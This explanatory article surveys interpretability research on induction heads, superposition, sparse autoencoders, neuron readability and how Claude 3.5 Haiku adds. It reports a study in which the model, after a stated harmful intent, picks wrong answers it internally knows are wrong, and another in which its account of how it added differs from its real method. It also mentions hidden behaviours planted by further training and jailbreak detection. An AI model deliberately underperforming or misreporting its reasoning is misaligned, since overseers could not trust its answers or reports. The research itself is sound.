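2. The induction head, in the second layer, computes its key at "Dursley" from that copy. The key now amounts to "preceded by Mrs".
3. At the second "Mrs", the induction head's query matches keys that amount to "preceded by Mrs", so the head attends to "Dursley".
4. The induction head's value and output matrices copy "Dursley" and raise its score as the next token.

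With a for the vector of token A, and W′ for the matrices of the first-layer head, the score that decides whether the second A attends to B is roughly

W_Q a · W_K (W′_O W′_V a) / √d

B does not appear in this expression and affects only what the head copies, so the same weights work for any pair of tokens. A one-layer model of this kind cannot match tokens this way, because its key at B contains nothing about the previous token. If A has not occurred earlier, the induction head attends to the first token of the text and adds almost nothing.

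Elhage and colleagues checked this account against the weights. In the induction heads, the matrices that compare queries with shifted keys favoured matches between identical tokens, and the matrices that turn values into scores favoured copying. The heads also worked on repeated sequences of random tokens, where knowledge of English doesn't help. The team later corrected a software error and found that two of the induction heads also used a head that attends to several recent tokens, so the two-head account is a minimal version of the mechanism.

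Judging from the attention patterns alone, the first-layer head appears to do nothing except attend to the previous token. Its purpose becomes clear only from the weights that connect it to the second layer.

### Do induction heads explain in-context learning?

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) proposed that induction heads might account for most in-context learning, even in large models. The paper measured in-context learning as the difference in loss between the 50th and the 500th token of a text. This gap is larger the more a model benefits from the preceding text.

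"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" tracks 34 models through training and measures the gap between their loss at the 50th token and their lower loss at the 500th. In models with more than one layer, the gap grew suddenly from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 nats after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training, then stayed there. A gap of 0.4 means the model typically gives the right token about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50. Induction heads formed in the same period. One-layer models developed no induction heads and little in-context learning.

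Two things happening together might share a cause, so Olsson and colleagues also changed the architecture. They let each head blend the previous token's key into the current one:

new key at j = σ · key at j + (1 − σ) · key at j−1

where training sets σ, a number between 0 and 1. This supplies the shift that otherwise takes a separate head. One-layer models now developed in-context learning, and deeper models developed it earlier than before. In small attention-only models, ablating the induction heads removed almost all of the gap.

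The account also predicts a specific mistake. The opening of *Harry Potter* mentions "Mrs Dursley" twice before the first "Mrs Potter". Once induction heads formed, models became worse at predicting "Potter" there because they predicted a repeat of "Dursley".

Olsson and colleagues acknowledged that their evidence was weaker for large models. They had no ablations of these models, only the timing and some striking examples. In a model with 13 billion parameters, one head that met their definition of an induction head also attended to matching words across English, French and German sentences. Another attended to earlier lines of the same category in a made-up sorting task, with about 65% of its attention in the right places. They also suggested that the timing might have a different explanation, because models might be learning at that point to connect heads across layers in general, with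 induction as only one of the results.

### The heads behind few-shot learning

Olsson and colleagues noted that "in-context learning" had two meanings and used it to mean the loss gap. Many other researchers use the term for few-shot learning, in which a model infers a task from a few examples. A mechanism can improve one without the other. Copying what followed a word the last time it appeared helps a model predict text in a long document full of recurring names, but it cannot produce "slow" in the prompt about opposites, because "slow" does not occur there.

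Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads with function-vector heads, whose outputs represent the task that the examples demonstrate. To find these, they averaged each head's output over many prompts for one task. They then gave the model prompts in which they had shuffled the answers, so that the examples no longer demonstrated the task, and inserted the average:

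score = P(right answer, average inserted) − P(right answer, nothing inserted)

This is activation patching with an average from many runs. In nearly all the models, combining the averages from the highest-scoring heads and adding the result to the residual stream restored most of the accuracy lost to shuffling.

In 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, Yin and Steinhardt compared the 2% of heads with the highest induction scores to the 2% with the highest function-vector scores. The two groups did not overlap in seven models and overlapped by only 5–15% in the other five. But function-vector heads typically had higher induction scores than 90–95% of all heads, and induction heads ranked similarly high on function-vector scores. Ablating many induction heads will therefore remove some function-vector heads too.

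When Yin and Steinhardt ignored the overlap between induction heads and function-vector heads, ablating induction heads lowered few-shot accuracy more than ablating random heads. When they left the top function-vector heads intact, ablating the remaining induction heads in models with more than a billion parameters did about as little harm as ablating random heads. Ablating function-vector heads while leaving the top induction heads intact still lowered accuracy considerably. However, ablating induction heads affected the loss gap more than ablating function-vector heads did in models above 345 million parameters, though the difference shrank as models grew.

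The induction pattern was real, and its mechanism was well understood in small models, but it explained only part of what people meant by in-context learning. It seemed to explain the rest because two different measurements were both called in-context learning and two kinds of attention head overlapped.

The comparison is somewhat lopsided. Yin and Steinhardt chose function-vector heads for their effect on few-shot answers, though they tested them on different tasks. They chose induction heads only by their attention patterns, so a head with a clear induction pattern would have counted as one even if its value vectors were too small to affect the output much. In their smallest model, the two kinds of head also mattered about equally.

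Induction may still matter for how few-shot learning develops. In the models that Yin and Steinhardt followed through training, induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function-vector heads at around step 16,000, yet few-shot accuracy began to rise when the induction heads appeared. Many function-vector heads started as induction heads. Yin and Steinhardt conjecture that induction, the simpler mechanism, helps models learn the more complex function-vector mechanism. Researchers could test this by removing induction heads during training. A function-vector head's score does not show how the head works out the task from the examples.

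### Why a model attends to the wrong answer

In a study in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), researchers tried to explain why certain attention heads attend where they do. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model, 129 questions with two possible answers each, and it got all of them right. When they put a statement of harmful intent before each question, accuracy fell to 48.1%, about the same as guessing.

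When the model gave the wrong option, it usually still represented the right one as correct. The team described its activations with features from a learned dictionary, similar to that of a sparse autoencoder, and found that a feature for "correct answer" was more active on the right option in 93% of cases. The heads that normally select the answer often attended to the wrong option, so the errors can't all be explained by a later layer reversing a correct choice.

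To find out why, the researchers looked at the attention scores before softmax. Such a score is a product of a query and a key. If the query is a sum q₁ + q₂ and the key a sum k₁ + k₂, then the score is

q₁·k₁ + q₁·k₂ + q₂·k₁ + q₂·k₂

and each term shows how much one pair of features raises or lowers attention. Normally, a query feature for "need an answer" combines with the key feature for "correct answer" to raise attention to the right option. With harmful intent stated, a second pair lowered attention. It consisted of a query feature that the team named "refuse and redirect" and key features that detect harm. In a typical answer-selecting head, this interaction was 3.4 standard deviations below the average for random pairs of features.

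Softmax ignores any amount added equally to all scores, so the second pair can change which option wins only if it lowers the right option's score more. With invented numbers:

| Contribution to the score | Right option | Wrong option |
|---|---|---|
| "Need an answer" with "correct answer" | 4 | 1 |
| "Refuse and redirect" with harm detection | −3.5 | 0 |
| Total | 0.5 | 1 |

The first row alone would give the right option 95% of the attention that the two options share. With both rows, it gets 38%.

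A plot of the attention pattern could show that these heads attended to the wrong option, but not which features had lowered the right option's score. It also could not show that the interaction between "refuse and redirect" and the "correct answer" feature was negligible, so a reader might naturally but wrongly guess that the first acts against the second.

The researchers then tested the explanation by intervening. Suppressing the "refuse and redirect" feature restored accuracy to 93%. Suppressing it only in the queries of some middle-layer heads had the same effect, which is good evidence that the feature works by changing where those heads attend. Strengthening harm detection on the wrong option, which should penalise both options alike, restored accuracy to 81%.

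The opposite change, weakening harm detection on the right option, did not reliably work, perhaps because the model detects harm through many features across many layers. The dictionary also left part of the activations unexplained, and that part interacted with "refuse and redirect" in ways Anthropic had not worked out. Anthropic presents the study as preliminary, and it does not establish where the mechanism came from. The base model, which had not yet been trained to act as an assistant, still answered every question correctly after the harmful statements. Assistant training may have created the mechanism or extended one that the base model already had.

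## Whether individual neurons can be read

Anthropic used features such as "refuse and redirect" to explain why Claude 3.5 Haiku chose wrong answers. These features came from a dictionary that a second network had learned from the model's activations. Researchers disagree about whether the second network is necessary. Some want to build explanations from the model's own neurons, while others think individual neurons respond to too many unrelated things for that to work.

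Neurons are the obvious candidates because an MLP's output is a sum with one term for each of them. Leaving out a constant,

MLP(h) = a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + … + aₙwₙ

where aᵢ is the activation of neuron i, and wᵢ is the fixed vector that it adds to the residual stream. To read a neuron, researchers need to know which inputs make it active and what adding its vector does to the rest of the computation.

Early researchers had trouble reading individual neurons because some responded to unrelated inputs. In InceptionV1, an image-recognition network from 2014, one neuron responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it appears to have several unrelated functions.

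### Three features in two dimensions

Superposition would explain why such neurons exist. Elhage, Hume and colleagues studied the idea in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), using small networks that squeeze a list of features x into a shorter list h and then try to recover it:

h = Wx

x̂ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Suppose there are three features, each either 0 or 1, and h has only two numbers. The network can still give each feature its own direction by spacing the directions 120 degrees apart:

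A = (1, 0)

B = (−0.5, 0.866)

C = (−0.5, −0.866)

To recover a feature, the network takes the dot product of h and that feature's direction. If only A is on, h is (1, 0) and the three results are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. With b = 0, ReLU turns these into 1, 0 and 0, which matches the input. If A and B are both on, h is (0.5, 0.866) and the network recovers 0.5, 0.5 and 0, so A and B each appear at half strength. If all three are on, their directions cancel out, so h is (0, 0) and the network recovers none of them.

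How well this arrangement works depends on how often features occur together. If each feature is on independently with probability p, the triangle makes an error whenever two or more are on, which happens with probability 3p² − 2p³. A network that represents A and B on separate axes and leaves out C makes an error whenever C is on, which happens with probability p.

| How often each feature is on | Errors with the triangle | Errors when ignoring C |
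|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.03% | 1% |
| 10% | 2.8% | 10% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 80% | 89.6% | 80% |

A network therefore benefits from overlapping features when they are rare, as most properties of a text are. Trained networks did overlap rare features. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes one with 400 features to store in 30 neurons. When features were common, the network stored 30 of them, one per neuron, and left out the rest. As features became rarer, it stored four in three neurons or three in two.

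In the triangle, neither number in h corresponds to just one feature. The first is positive for A and negative for B or C, and the second is positive for B and negative for C, so anyone who studied either number alone would call it polysemantic.

But polysemantic neurons can exist without superposition, as *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out. Suppose a network stores two features in the activations of two neurons, along the directions (0.707, 0.707) and (0.707, −0.707). Both neurons respond to both features, but the directions are at right angles, so the features do not interfere. Finding a polysemantic neuron is therefore not enough to show that a network represents more features than it has dimensions.

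### How a sparse autoencoder is trained

If features overlap, researchers have to find their directions before they can study them. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to do this by rewriting an activation h as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary:

f = ReLU(W_e h + b_e)

ĥ = W_d f + b_d

The list f is usually much longer than h. Each of its numbers says how strongly one dictionary entry is active, and the matching column of W_d is that entry's direction. Training minimises

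‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

while keeping the columns of W_d at a fixed length. The first term penalises inaccurate reconstruction and the second penalises activity in the dictionary, with λ setting the balance. Some newer SAEs instead allow only a fixed number of entries to be active.

The triangle shows why the second term helps. When only B is on, h is (−0.5, 0.866). A dictionary that contains B's direction can reproduce h with a single entry at strength 1, for a penalty of λ. A dictionary that contains only the positive and negative axis directions needs two entries, at strengths 0.5 and 0.866, for a penalty of 1.37λ. Training therefore favours the directions of the original features, provided those features are sparse. Researchers then label each entry by looking at the texts that activate it most.

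This objective rewards reconstruction of the activations but doesn't measure whether the model uses the dictionary's entries. Small reconstruction errors can also make the model's predictions much worse. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that replacing the residual stream at one layer with an SAE's reconstruction usually made predictions as poor as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Tracing a circuit requires SAEs at several layers, which can degrade predictions further.

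### Why confidence in sparse autoencoders fell

In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team published *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks* (Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues). The team had tried to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including kinds of jailbreak absent from the training data. A linear probe on the model's ordinary activations was nearly perfect, even on the unfamiliar prompts. The best single sparse autoencoder (SAE) feature could not fit the training data. A combination of about 20 features did well on prompts like those in training but clearly worse on unfamiliar ones. A probe trained on the SAE's reconstructions also did worse on unfamiliar prompts than one trained on the original activations, which suggests that the reconstructions had lost relevant information. The team then gave SAE research a lower priority.

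In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) looked for conditions that would favour SAEs. They tested probes on 113 datasets, including under harder conditions with few examples, unbalanced classes, wrong labels or a shift between training and test data. Probes built on SAE features won on some datasets, but any reasonable method would win on some of so many. The researchers therefore chose a method for each dataset by its performance on validation data, first from ordinary methods only and then with SAE probes among the options. Adding the SAE probes brought no consistent improvement.

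Both studies gave the methods labelled examples of what to look for, which favours probes. SAEs might still help find things nobody has thought to label. But the results remove one argument for SAEs, because dictionaries that cleanly captured the model's own concepts should have made known concepts easier to detect, particularly with little data.

Some developers have moved away from sparse autoencoders (SAEs). Goodfire, an interpretability start-up, released an interface for steering a language model in *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders*, but had deprecated it by February 2026. At Anthropic, the team that had aimed to decompose models completely now puts more weight on near-term safety work, according to Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026). But Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the insides of models, lists new SAEs for Gemma 4 and Qwen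 3.5.

### The argument that neurons were readable all along

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire challenged the reason for using SAEs. He had helped pioneer the study of individual neurons at OpenAI and had believed the superposition account. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he argues that the field misread its early evidence and that researchers can study neurons directly.

Part of Cammarata's case concerns InceptionV1. Its neuron for cats and cars responds to a V shape that cats and cars share, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. Another famous example was a circuit in which a car feature appeared to spread into unrelated dog neurons. Cammarata and Chris Olah found it in 2019 and interpreted it as superposition. In the triangle example, a later step recovers A, B and C from their overlapping directions, but Cammarata says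 nothing in InceptionV1 recovers the car from the dog neurons. He knows of no second published circuit of this kind.

He also retrained InceptionV1, whose last layer had almost no neurons that were easy to interpret. With later improvements in architecture and the same size and training data, he rates 99–100% of that layer's neurons as easily interpretable. He trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. A single neuron covered many kinds of car in the small versions, while the larger ones had separate neurons for specific kinds. If unrelated concepts shared neurons because the network lacked room, the small versions should have had more arbitrary mixtures.

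Cammarata proposes that neurons in language models acquire extra functions through what he calls recursive generalisation. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw the neuron only after training might think it combined two unrelated things.

The idea that the different concepts a neuron responds to are related needs careful testing, because a person can connect almost any two concepts with enough intermediate steps. Watching a neuron develop during training is better evidence than an explanation made up afterwards. Cammarata did this with the least legible neurons he could find in a retrained InceptionV1, and he reports that they grew into neighbouring concepts. A comparison with randomly paired concepts would show how often raters see a connection where none exists.

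Even if he is right about neurons, superposition could occur elsewhere. Qwen3-32B, one of the language models he studied, has a vocabulary of about 152,000 tokens but a residual stream with only 5,120 dimensions, so the stream cannot give every token a direction at right angles to all the others.

### From 1.7% to 90%

Cammarata and his colleagues estimate from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B that about 90% of neuron poles have a single main job, though many of these also respond to a few closely related things. About 7% combine two related jobs, and the team cannot yet explain about 2–4%. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata had started rated only about 1.7% of neurons as interpretable, by its most generous measure. *Towards Monosemanticity*, an Anthropic study from the same year, scored neurons in a small one-layer model from 0 to 14. The median score was 0, meaning the rater could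 not form any hypothesis about the neuron.

The 1.7% and 90% figures describe different things, so the difference between them doesn't measure progress. In the OpenAI project, which studied the 2019 model GPT-2 XL, a language model wrote an explanation of each neuron and then tried to simulate the neuron's activations from that explanation alone. A neuron with one clear job could still fail this test if the explanation was poor or the simulation inaccurate. Cammarata's estimate is about how many jobs a pole has.

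A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation. Many recent models use a design called SwiGLU, in which a neuron multiplies two numbers that it computes from the residual stream h:

activation = SiLU(g·h) × (u·h)

Here g and u are lists of weights. SiLU(z) = z·sigmoid(z) acts as a gate that is close to zero when z is strongly negative and close to z when z is strongly positive. The second factor can be positive or negative, so a neuron may add its vector for one kind of input and subtract it for another.

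Counting a neuron's positive and negative poles separately makes sense, but it makes neurons look more specific. In the triangle, the first number is positive for A and negative for both B and C, while the second is positive for B and negative for C. Three of the four poles each correspond to a single feature, although neither number does. The triangle is still superposition because it represents three features with two numbers, so a high share of single-feature poles doesn't rule out superposition.

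Whether a neuron seems to have a single function also depends on the activation threshold. If weak activations count, a neuron for the Titanic also responds to other voyages and to steam engines. In small samples that Cammarata examined more closely, about 97% of the neurons were not arbitrary mixtures when he considered only strong activations. Faulty tools can make a neuron look more mixed than it is. One tool used only the text before a token and assigned the Titanic neuron several unrelated functions, when the neuron was often detecting that "boat" came next. The answer also depends on what counts as one function, for instance whether closely related idioms in two languages count as one or two.

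Nobody has shown how much of the increase each of these changes accounts for. Applying the 2023 scoring to Qwen3-32B, and the new audit to GPT-2 XL, would separate the effect of better models from that of more generous criteria. The InceptionV1 results suggest that architecture accounts for some of the increase, at least in image models. Cammarata himself calls the figure a rough pointer and warns against relying on it too heavily. Qwen3-32B has about 1.6 million neurons, so if nobody understands 2–4% of their poles, that is still about 65,000 to 130,000 poles.

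### Three tests on one language model

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a technical companion to the essay, replaces the overall score with more specific tests. It studies Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model. Each layer of an MoE model has many small MLPs, called experts, instead of one large MLP, and a router selects a few experts for each token.

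To test how many neurons matter at one time, they first ablated the weakest 92.2% of each token's activations in the selected experts, and the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. Most of a neuron's influence came from its extreme activations, above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd.

To study what neurons do, Tigges and colleagues traced which earlier components drive each neuron and which later ones use its output, then grouped similar cases into "modes". Two texts about different subjects can belong to the same mode if the neuron plays the same part in both. Most neurons had one mode, or one whose effects far outweighed those of the others. A neuron for Colorado, for example, had a rare second mode for tornadoes. They acknowledge that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

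They then had AI agents experiment on neurons and write short descriptions of them. They tested each description in three ways:

- A judge model used it to predict whether the neuron would fire in a passage, and was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.
- A simulation used it to estimate the neuron's activation at each token. In the range of strong activations, substituting these estimates recovered 73% of the restorable damage from ablating the neuron.
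- A model used it to write text that made the neuron fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The second result is the most impressive because a description has to capture how strongly the neuron fires, and the score depends on the effect on the model. If ablating a neuron raised the loss by 0.010, and all of that increase could be reversed, using the simulation would still leave an increase of 0.0027.

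The 95% comes from an easier test than telling passages about Colorado from passages about Utah. Most random passages have nothing to do with Colorado, so even the description "western American states" would do well. Accuracy can also be misleading when a neuron rarely fires. Suppose it fires in one passage in 1,000 and the judge is right 95% of the time for both kinds of passage. In 1,000 passages, the judge would wrongly flag about 50, so only about 2% of the passages it flagged would be ones in which the neuron fires.

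The ablation result also depends on which neurons researchers count. The model has a shared expert that processes every token, and Tigges and colleagues left it untouched. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) calculates that the procedure keeps about 18% of the active neurons when the shared expert is included. When all the neurons are ranked together, keeping the strongest 12% holds the rise in loss to 2.9%. That is still a minority, but larger than the 7.8% in the original result.

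A small average rise in loss can also come from large rises on a few tokens. For a model with a loss of 2, a rise of 2.9% is an average of 0.058 per token. The average would be the same if the loss rose by 5.8 on one token in 100 and did not change on the rest.

### What a neuron adds to the output

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at the vectors that neurons add to the residual stream as well as the inputs that activate them. Both are researchers at Anthropic, one of them in its Fellows Program.

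To turn these vectors into words, they used the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, a technique that Anthropic introduced in July 2026. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, use it to find the concepts that a model is ready to put into words. A Jacobian is a table of rates of change. In this case, each entry says how much one number in the final residual stream would change if one number at an earlier layer changed slightly. The J-lens averages these tables over many positions in many texts:

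J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final) / ∂h(ℓ)

For a vector v at layer ℓ, it then calculates

word scores = W_U · norm(J(ℓ)v)

where norm is the model's final rescaling step and W_U is the matrix that normally turns the final residual stream into a score for every token. The highest-scoring words show what adding v would, on average, make the model more inclined to write.

Neuron 2,760 in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct raises the word "John" both when the answer is the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it is the author of the fourth Gospel. Its activation is negative in these cases, so it raises "John" by subtracting its vector. The inputs suggest that the neuron has two unrelated functions, and an automated description of when it activates does not mention John, but the output suggests that it has the single function of raising "John".

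Shone and Dunlap found that neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the meaning stayed roughly the same in most layers. Making the model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact.

These results depend partly on the lens, which describes everything in words from the vocabulary and so may reveal little about a neuron that, say, tracks how many brackets are open. The lens also averages over contexts, which can hide effects. If a vector raises the score of "John" by 2 in half of all contexts and lowers it by 2 in the other half, the average effect is zero, even though the vector changes the score every time. Some positions also add a lot of noise. A later version from Anthropic, the J++ lens,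 groups similar activations, calculates a separate Jacobian for each group and largely discards the groups that give poor results. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic commissioned, describes the original lens as useful but limited, and suitable for generating hypotheses about odd behaviour.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tested neurons on practical tasks. Neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search did, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. SAEs had also fallen short of such classifiers. Unlike SAEs, neurons are already part of the model and need no separate training. Steering the model's behaviour with neurons worked about as well as using trained methods. Neurons also helped an auditor find behaviours that someone had hidden in a model through further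 training.

### Describing neurons and explaining capabilities

Researchers with an accurate description of every neuron would still have to work out how the neurons produce a capability together. In the network that adds modulo 113, a formula with a single frequency fits most neurons well, but a list of neurons labelled "frequency 14" or "frequency 35" would not show that the network adds. Nanda and colleagues learned that from the weights that combine the neurons' outputs into a score for each answer.

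Large models make this much harder because they use so many neurons at a time. inneratom-ai tested 23 open models and measured how many neurons each must keep per token to hold the rise in loss to 2.9%. The required share fell with size in all four families of ordinary, non-MoE models, but the number rose:

| Models | Neurons needed per token, smallest model | Neurons needed per token, largest model |
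|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 14,000 | 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 31,000 | 187,000 |
| OLMo | 45,000 | 105,000 |
| Granite | 121,000 | 170,000 |

At one description per second, reading the list of neuron descriptions for a single token in the largest Gemma 3 model would take more than three days. Most of those neurons may have nothing to do with the capability in question, so researchers need a way to select the ones that do. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) built a method that does this by using gradients to trace circuits through neurons. They found that neurons were as sparse a basis as SAE features, which weakens the case for replacing neurons with a learned dictionary.

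Critics of Cammarata's essay doubt that it brings explanations of whole capabilities much closer. In *Media Monitor*'s summary of MIT Technology Review's reporting, Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch and says it makes none of the underlying problems easier, though in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025) he had written of the field's rapidly growing number of successes. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind finds the work interesting but does not think it significantly changes the overall picture.

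Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center objects that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models, and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic impression. His figure does not necessarily contradict Cammarata's 90%, because someone could know the main function of nearly every neuron and still understand very little of what the neurons compute together. Cammarata accepts that what he reports is not a complete solution, and that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question.

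Potts's charge that the work is a hunch applies better to the essay, which is presented as a working hypothesis, than to the companion paper, which includes ablations and tests of its descriptions. But those tests predicted neuron activations, not which questions the model would get wrong. Gao and colleagues did predict their sparse model's mistakes with brackets.

The choice of texts matters too. testingthewaters (2026) notes in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that one purpose of interpretability is to anticipate problems in unseen situations. A description that works on ordinary text may fail in those situations. Tigges and colleagues can describe neurons best when the neurons fire strongly on familiar kinds of text, but a rare mode, like the one for tornadoes, could become important when the input is unusual.

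## How large language models add, as far as it has been traced

Researchers can rarely check a description of a neuron or feature on every input that matters, but they can for the addition of two numbers from 0 to 99. There are only 10,000 such problems, so researchers can run them all and record when each part of a model is active. Large language models learned to add from text without being designed to, whereas Nanda and colleagues trained a small network only on addition modulo 113.

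In March 2025, Anthropic published two companion papers that trace how Claude 3.5 Haiku, then its lightweight commercial model, adds 36 and 59. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to addition and many other behaviours.

### A readable stand-in for the model

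The method begins with a second network that imitates the model's MLPs. This network, a cross-layer transcoder, has a large dictionary of features like a sparse autoencoder, but it predicts what comes out of the MLPs from what goes into them. With x(ℓ) for the residual stream at layer ℓ, it computes

a(ℓ) = JumpReLU(W_enc(ℓ) x(ℓ))

ŷ(ℓ) = W(1→ℓ) a(1) + W(2→ℓ) a(2) + … + W(ℓ→ℓ) a(ℓ)

Here a(ℓ) lists how active each feature is, JumpReLU sets values below a threshold to zero, and ŷ(ℓ) is the predicted output of the MLP at layer ℓ. Each feature reads from one layer but can contribute to the MLP output of that layer and every later one.

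A cross-layer transcoder makes explanations shorter. In one example, simpler transcoders, one for each layer, produced a chain of seven features that all stood for Copenhagen, and the cross-layer version reduced them to features in the first layer. But if the real model uses such a chain, the shorter explanation hides it.

Ameisen and colleagues swap all of a model's MLPs for the transcoder and call the result a replacement model. For an 18-layer research model, the replacement predicted the same next token as the original about half the time. The test left out tokens that the original got wrong or predicted with at least 80% confidence, so it excluded the easiest cases. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the largest transcoder had 30 million features, about 235 of them active per token, and a reconstruction error of 21.7%.

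To study a single prompt, the team corrects the replacement model by adding back the difference between each MLP's real output and the transcoder's prediction. The team also holds the attention patterns and rescaling factors at the values they had in the original model. These corrections guarantee that the replacement model gives exactly the original's output on that prompt, so the match is not evidence for the explanation.

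With attention and rescaling fixed, one feature's direct influence on another is a simple product:

influence of s on t = activation of s × weight from s to t

The total input to t is the sum of these influences. An attribution graph draws the features as nodes and the influences as arrows, from the tokens of the prompt to the predicted token. Suppose a feature for "the sum ends in 5" receives 3.0 from a feature for "6 plus 9", −0.4 from another feature and 0.9 from the added-back errors, for a total of 3.5. Researchers can trace the 3.0 further back, but not the 0.9, because the error nodes have no inputs.

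A full graph can have millions of arrows even for a short prompt. An algorithm removes the weakest parts. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes, and the smaller graph explains about 20% less of the behaviour. Researchers then label the remaining features and group similar ones by hand.

### Two routes to 95

For 36 + 59, the graph shows one route that estimates the size of the sum and another that works out its last digit. Lindsey and colleagues labelled features along them roughly as follows:

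| Stage | Size of the sum | Last digit |
|---|---|---|
| One number | Add something near 57 | Add something ending in 9 |
| Both numbers | Something near 36 plus something near 60 | Something ending in 6 plus something ending in 9 |
| The sum | Near 92 | Ends in 5 |

Together these give 95, because 95 is the number ending in 5 closest to 92. Ameisen and colleagues' more detailed diagram splits the size route into a coarser and a finer part.

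The middle row contains what the team calls lookup-table features, and a short argument shows why the model needs some such step. Before the threshold, a feature that reads both numbers directly has the value

p(a, b) = u(a) + v(b) + constant

It follows that

p(1, 4) + p(2, 3) = p(1, 3) + p(2, 4)

A feature for "the sum is 5" would have to be above its threshold for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. The equation forces at least one of 1 + 3 and 2 + 4 above the threshold too, and their sums are 4 and 6. A single step therefore can't produce a general feature for a sum, but it can produce one for a specific pair of digits. If a last digit of 6 in the first number and a last digit of 9 in the second each contribute 1, a threshold of 1.5 makes the feature respond only when both are present. A later feature for "ends in 5" can then combine the features for 6 and 9, 7 and 8, and so on.

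The graph describes the stand-in, so the team tested it on the real model by flipping groups of features to the negative of their normal values. Flipping the features for "ends in 6" disrupted the last-digit route but left the size route mostly intact, and the model confidently answered 98, which is the right size for the original sum but has the last digit of 9 + 9. By the same logic, flipping "ends in 9" should have given 92, but the model answered 91, and Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading too much into the exact digits. Flipping the size features disrupted the estimate and left the last-digit route alone. When the team flipped the lookup feature for 6 and 9, the model's answers spread over about five numbers.

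These results are good evidence that the two routes are partly separate and that both affect the answer. The evidence for individual arrows in the graph is weaker. Flipping a feature is more drastic than removing it, and Lindsey and colleagues chose the range of layers in which each intervention had the largest effect. In the earlier layers, the procedure guarantees some of the effects that the graph predicts. They therefore rely most on changes in the model's answer.

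They also asked the model how it had got 95. It replied that it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. The graph for this longer conversation contained the same features. The model does look up 6 + 9, as a schoolchild would, but along the traced route it gets the tens digit by estimating the size of the sum, not by carrying a 1. According to Lindsey and colleagues, the explanation and the method differ because the model learns to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, but learns to add through adjustments that made its predictions more accurate.

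The same features appear in texts that don't look like arithmetic. The lookup feature for 6 and 9 was active in a table of astronomical observations, where the model had to predict the end minute of a period that started at minute 6 and lasted about 39 minutes. It was also active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal was founded in 1960, so adding the volume number to 1959 gives the year of publication, 1995. Replacing this feature with the one for 9 and 9 changed the model's prediction to 1998. The lookup step is therefore part of a more general ability to add, although the graphs do not explain how the model recognises that a citation requires addition.

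### Heuristics and trigonometry

Ameisen and colleagues compare their results with those of two other groups, who had described addition in language models differently. Nikankin and colleagues (2024) studied neurons and concluded that the models used a "bag of heuristics". Some neurons respond to a property of one of the numbers and others to a property of the result, such as its range or its remainder after division. Each neuron raises the scores of the answers that fit its pattern, and the right answer ends up with the highest score.

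Anthropic found features that match these heuristics and worked out how they feed into one another. To do this, the team examined the weights between features, which are the same for every prompt. These weights are generally hard to interpret because many connect features that are never active together. When the team kept only features active on at least 10 of the 10,000 sums, most of the connections made sense. Almost no feature represented the complete answer before the last few layers.

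Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) started from the way models represent numbers. They found components that track a number's size and others that repeat every 2, 5, 10 or 100 numbers, like hands on clocks of different speeds. Keeping only these components preserved much of the models' performance on addition, which fits a version of the Clock algorithm from modular addition. A simplified calculation for 36 + 59 gives each candidate answer c the score cos(2π(95 − c)/T) for each period T:

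| Period T | c = 95 | c = 94 | c = 85 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.309 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.809 | 1 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.998 | 0.809 |
| Sum | 4 | 1.116 | 3.809 |

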